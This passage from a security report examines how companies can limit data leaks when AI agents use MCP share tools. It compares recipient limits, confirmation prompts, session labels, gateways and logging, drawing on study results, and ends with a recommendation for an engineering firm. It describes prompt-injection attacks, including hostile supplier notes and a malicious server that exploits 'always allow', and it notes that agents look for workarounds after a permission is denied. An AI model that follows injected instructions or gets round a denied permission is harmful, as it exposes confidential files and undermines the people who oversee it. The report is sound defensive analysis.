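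An organisation that removes a tool loses only the work that the tool did. Data can still leak through any other tool that can get the same result, such as one that saves files into a client's folder, or one that controls a browser where the employee has logged in to the document service. An agent may find such a tool without an attacker's help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes agents looking for workarounds after someone denies a request. After removing a share tool, the reviewer should ask an agent to share a test file and watch what it tries.

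### Splitting servers, restricting recipients and narrowing credentials

A company can put reading tools in one server and writing tools in another, so that an employee can connect an agent to the reading server alone. An agent that follows injected instructions then has no sharing or sending tool to misuse. The split achieves nothing if the employee connects both servers to the same agent, and the reading server can still leak data if one of its tools fetches web addresses. The employee also has to start a new conversation to act on what the agent found, and any text they paste into it may contain hostile instructions.

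Restricting recipients to the organisation stops a prompt-injected agent from inviting an attacker's address. It also blocks clients, unless an administrator lists them as exceptions. The restriction belongs in the server's code or, better, in the settings of the mail or document service, where no instruction to the model can change it. Public links, groups with outside members and folders that outsiders can already open all need separate settings.

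The software enforcing the rule also needs a definition of who counts as an outsider. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested a program that turns users' plain-language rules into automatic checks on MCP calls. Users could limit email to one named domain. But the program couldn't enforce a rule against adding external attendees to calendar events, because its rule language couldn't distinguish internal domains from external ones.

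A recipient rule can also depend on the data being sent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a "permitted flow" rule that lets an agent send data only to people who are already allowed to read it. If Ana, Ben and Cy may read one document, and Ben, Cy and Dee may read another, the agent may send text drawn from both only to Ben and Cy. The rule suits email, but it would block nearly every call to a share tool, because the purpose of sharing is to add a reader.

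Narrower credentials limit what an agent can reach after a prompt injection. If its token opens only one project folder, the agent can't read salary files stored elsewhere. It can still send out everything in that folder through any open channel, and it can't help with work outside the folder. Giving the agent its own token, as Anthropic does for each Cowork session, also lets someone revoke the agent's access without cutting off the employee.

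### Asking a person to confirm

Requiring employees to confirm calls keeps the tool available and mainly rules out unattended work. It can stop a bad call on any channel that triggers a prompt, but only if the employee notices that something is wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were presumably harmless.

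Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew which requests were unsafe. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals, but hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

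| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

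More information clearly helped, but the gap between the last two rows could be chance, as only 20 people saw each version. Even with the best prompt, people let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real employees might do worse, because they rarely see attacks and so have less reason to be suspicious than people in a study where half the requests were attacks.

Many users also stop paying attention to the prompts. Of the 16 people in a separate study by Li and colleagues, 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and found that users had set the agent to act without asking in 80 of them.

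OX Security showed that such a permission can extend to sensitive files. According to Muncaster, OX connected Claude Code to a malicious MCP server that first asked for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for sensitive files, including one of a type that often holds passwords and access keys, and got them without another prompt. Anthropic replied, in OX's paraphrase, that this is the documented behaviour after a user grants "always allow", and that the model's detection of malicious content is a best-effort measure, not a security boundary.

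OX used Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that was already old in 2026. A current model might well refuse the second request, but the permission would still cover it. Anthropic's answer fairly describes the product, and it gives reviewers a reason not to count a prompt as a safeguard if employees can permanently switch it off.

The underlying problem is that the permission covers the whole tool, regardless of which file or recipient a call names. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, in which 291 calls went beyond what the user had approved, for instance by deleting files in a different project. "Always Allow" caught none of them because it never asks again. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides which calls are safe, caught 6, but it is designed to spot dangerous actions, not to track what the user has agreed to. The researchers' own program caught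 278 by attaching each permission to a particular folder, recipient or type of action. Most of these calls were not leaks, but the same kind of permission would let an employee approve sharing with one client without approving it for everyone.

A company can also reserve approval prompts for the calls that matter. Claude Code's prompts fell by 84% when Anthropic put the agent in a sandbox where it could work without asking. Every share with an outsider could still require approval. Experienced Claude Code users tend to approve calls automatically and interrupt when the agent goes off track, but an interruption comes too late for a share tool, which can expose a folder in one call.

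### Blocking tools once a session becomes risky

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent to have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The rule is similar to the lethal trifecta, but its third property is broader because it also covers tools that change things without sending data, such as one that deletes files. If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

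In Meta's example of an email assistant, a company could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. An agent can also switch between these restrictions partway through a task. It might research on the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta offers this as a design rule and reports no measurements. It also admits that a user may blindly confirm a warning, which is a serious weakness when human approval is the main fallback.

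Software can apply a similar rule by recording what the agent has read. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives each session a label with two parts: who may see its data and how far its content can be trusted. New text can only make the label stricter. For example, after the agent reads a stranger's web page, the session counts as suspicious, and the software blocks any tool that requires a trusted session.

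Share tools need particular care. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check of what the session has already read would find nothing confidential and allow the call, so the software has to check what the call itself would expose. The same applies to sharing by file ID, because the document never enters the session.

Simple blocking can make an agent nearly useless, because reading almost any outside text makes it lose access to the tools that send data. APPA tells the agent how to get a blocked call allowed, for instance by asking a manager to approve that one call. The agent can also read a hostile page in a separate, temporary context that returns only fixed fields, such as a ticket number and a severity level from a list. The page could still cause the agent to report the wrong severity, but it couldn't pass on an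 instruction. In one test, removing these suggestions cut the share of tasks completed from nearly 90% to 35%.

*SPA* (2026) shows that rules on how data may flow can stop few extra attacks while greatly reducing task completion. Its agent writes a plan before it reads untrusted data, and without flow rules, only four attacks succeeded in 949 runs. Adding the rules stopped those four, but task completion fell from 53% to 29%, typically because a later call needed something the agent had read. Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair because agents without these rules usually depend on people to approve their actions. In their tests, basic flow rules cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks.

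Whether to restrict a sending tool permanently or only in risky sessions depends on how staff use it. If nobody needs it to reach outsiders, a permanent restriction is simpler and harder to get around. If staff regularly use it to contact outsiders, blocking it only in risky sessions is more suitable, provided the software offers a way to finish the job. To block by session, a gateway needs the host to identify which calls belong to the same conversation, because the July 2026 protocol has no sessions. The gateway also can't detect hostile text that an employee pastes into the conversation.

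### Gateways and network rules

A gateway or proxy can inspect a tool's result before the model reads it. Anthropic does this in Claude Code and Cowork, where a small, fast model can do the checking. Anthropic accepts that the check adds delay and misses some attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested one model that removes suspicious instructions from results and another that removes unnecessary private data from the arguments of outgoing calls. The second would do little to stop leaks through a file-sharing tool, whose arguments hold only a file ID and an address.

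Some gateways let the agent search for tools as it needs them instead of listing every tool at the start. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways and found that searching for tools this way reduced successful attacks. Nearly all of the reduction was in attacks planted in the tools themselves. There was no clear difference for attacks in the data that tools return, such as a hostile email. Tool search therefore adds less for a company that has already reviewed its tool descriptions.

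Telling the agent to be careful is a poor substitute for these controls. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) tested a prompt that asked the agent to treat newly changed files as untrusted and check them against the user's request. Most attacks still succeeded, and the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

| Control | Successful attacks, without and with it | Useful tasks completed, without and with it |
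|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to distrust files (*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*) | 84.3% → 59.1% | 86.7% → 56.3% |
| Removing instructions from tool results (Bhagwatkar and colleagues) | 57.7% → 0% | 83.0% → 74.1% |
| Removing private data from arguments (Bhagwatkar and colleagues) | 57.7% → 18.2% | 83.0% → 70.0% |
| Showing tools on demand (Zheng and colleagues) | 47.2% → 30.9% | 87.2% → 85.1% |
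| Data-flow rules added to a planning agent (*SPA*) | 0.4% → 0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| Blocking calls based on where a file's contents came from (Hossain and colleagues) | 43.3% → 5.0% | 86.7% → 83.3% |
| Session labels with suggested remedies (Kravchenko and colleagues) | 30.0–39.5% → 0% | 90.0–92.5% → 88.0–90.0% |

These rows can't be ranked, because the tests used different models, tasks and attacks. The zeros call for the most caution. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used GPT-4o, now an old model, and warn that the attacks in the standard tests are weak. On a second test, their filter for tool results let 16.3% of attacks through. Kravchenko and colleagues used much newer models, but their corporate result comes from repeated runs of only 20 tasks, with accurate rules for every tool. Hossain and colleagues used two small open models (the row shows the result for the first) and assumed a complete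 record of what each tool did. When part of that record was missing, their software blocked many legitimate tasks.

A gateway monitors only the traffic between the host and the server. *The Approved Server Problem*, a post by Dumbris on a vendor's blog, points out that a dishonest server can bypass the gateway by opening its own connection to send data out. Egress control blocks that route, but it also breaks any function that needs an address the company has not allowed.

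Egress control also works when the user has been fooled. After the exercise in which an employee pasted in a colleague's hostile prompt, Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, namely blocking the outgoing request and denying access to the credentials file. But data can still leave through an approved service, as it does in a share call. The company also can't set network rules for a remote server that someone else runs.

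### Allowing the tool and keeping a log

Logging helps limit the damage after a leak. A company that knows which file went to which address can revoke access, change exposed passwords and warn the people affected. Logging leaves every channel open, so it doesn't prevent any work, but it doesn't stop leaks by itself.

Finding the leak in the log is harder. A typical entry for a shared file records the employee's account, the file, the recipient, the time and that the call succeeded. The entry is the same whether the employee asked for the share or a hostile document triggered it. This is why Anthropic prefers to inspect results before the model reads them. Its claim that after a successful theft "there's no after-the-fact signal to find" is slightly too strong, because an address the company has never dealt with is a signal, though that signal would be missing if the attacker were an existing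 client.

To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs the employee's original request and the text the agent read before the call. The host may have both, but the document service has neither. Software also tends to record refusals in more detail than successful calls, and a successful theft would look like an ordinary successful call. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports that a system of security checks stopped all 18 test violations and kept adequate records of them. The system kept adequate records for only 21 of 25 legitimate tasks, because ordinary successful calls didn't produce detailed authorisation records.

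Even a complete log needs a reader who can connect its entries. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who could see the full log approved about a third of the unsafe requests. Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Cowork's virtual machine prevented companies' security software from monitoring what the agent did inside it. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs later, which it concedes isn't live monitoring.

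Logs are more useful if they trigger an alert while there is still time to act. The document service could notify the security team when an agent shares a file with a new outside address, and hold the invitation for an hour. However, this would delay the first file sent to every new client.

### The share tool at the engineering firm

Each option leaves the firm with a different risk, and whoever approves the tool is accepting that risk.

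| Decision | What the bid managers lose | Risk the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the document server | Searching, reading and sharing through the agent | Staff connect an unapproved server |
| Remove the share tool | Sharing through the agent | Another tool can use the same permission |
| Put sharing in a separate server | Finding and sharing a file in one conversation | Someone connects both servers |
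| Restrict recipients to listed clients | Sharing with a new client until someone adds them | A bid goes to the wrong client |
| Limit the token to one folder | Sharing from anywhere else | Anything in that folder can leak |
| Confirm every share | Time, and sharing while they are away | Someone approves a bad request |
| Allow and log | Nothing | An outsider reads the file before anyone checks the log |

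The reviewer could reasonably offer the bid managers the share tool with several restrictions. The tool would run on its own server, with a token that opens only a "ready to send" folder for one project. Employees would put files into the folder by hand, and the server would accept only that project's client as a recipient. Each share would need confirmation in a prompt that shows the file's title and the client's name and has no "always allow" option.

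An injected agent could then do little more than send a client a file that an employee had already chosen for them, perhaps too early. An employee could still put the wrong file in the folder, and an attacker could still take over the client's account, but both can also happen when staff share files by hand. The managers lose some convenience because the agent can no longer pick the file. If they want that back, the head of the bids department has to accept in writing that a hostile document could control which file the agent sends, and that the last safeguard would be a click that might be made in a hurry.
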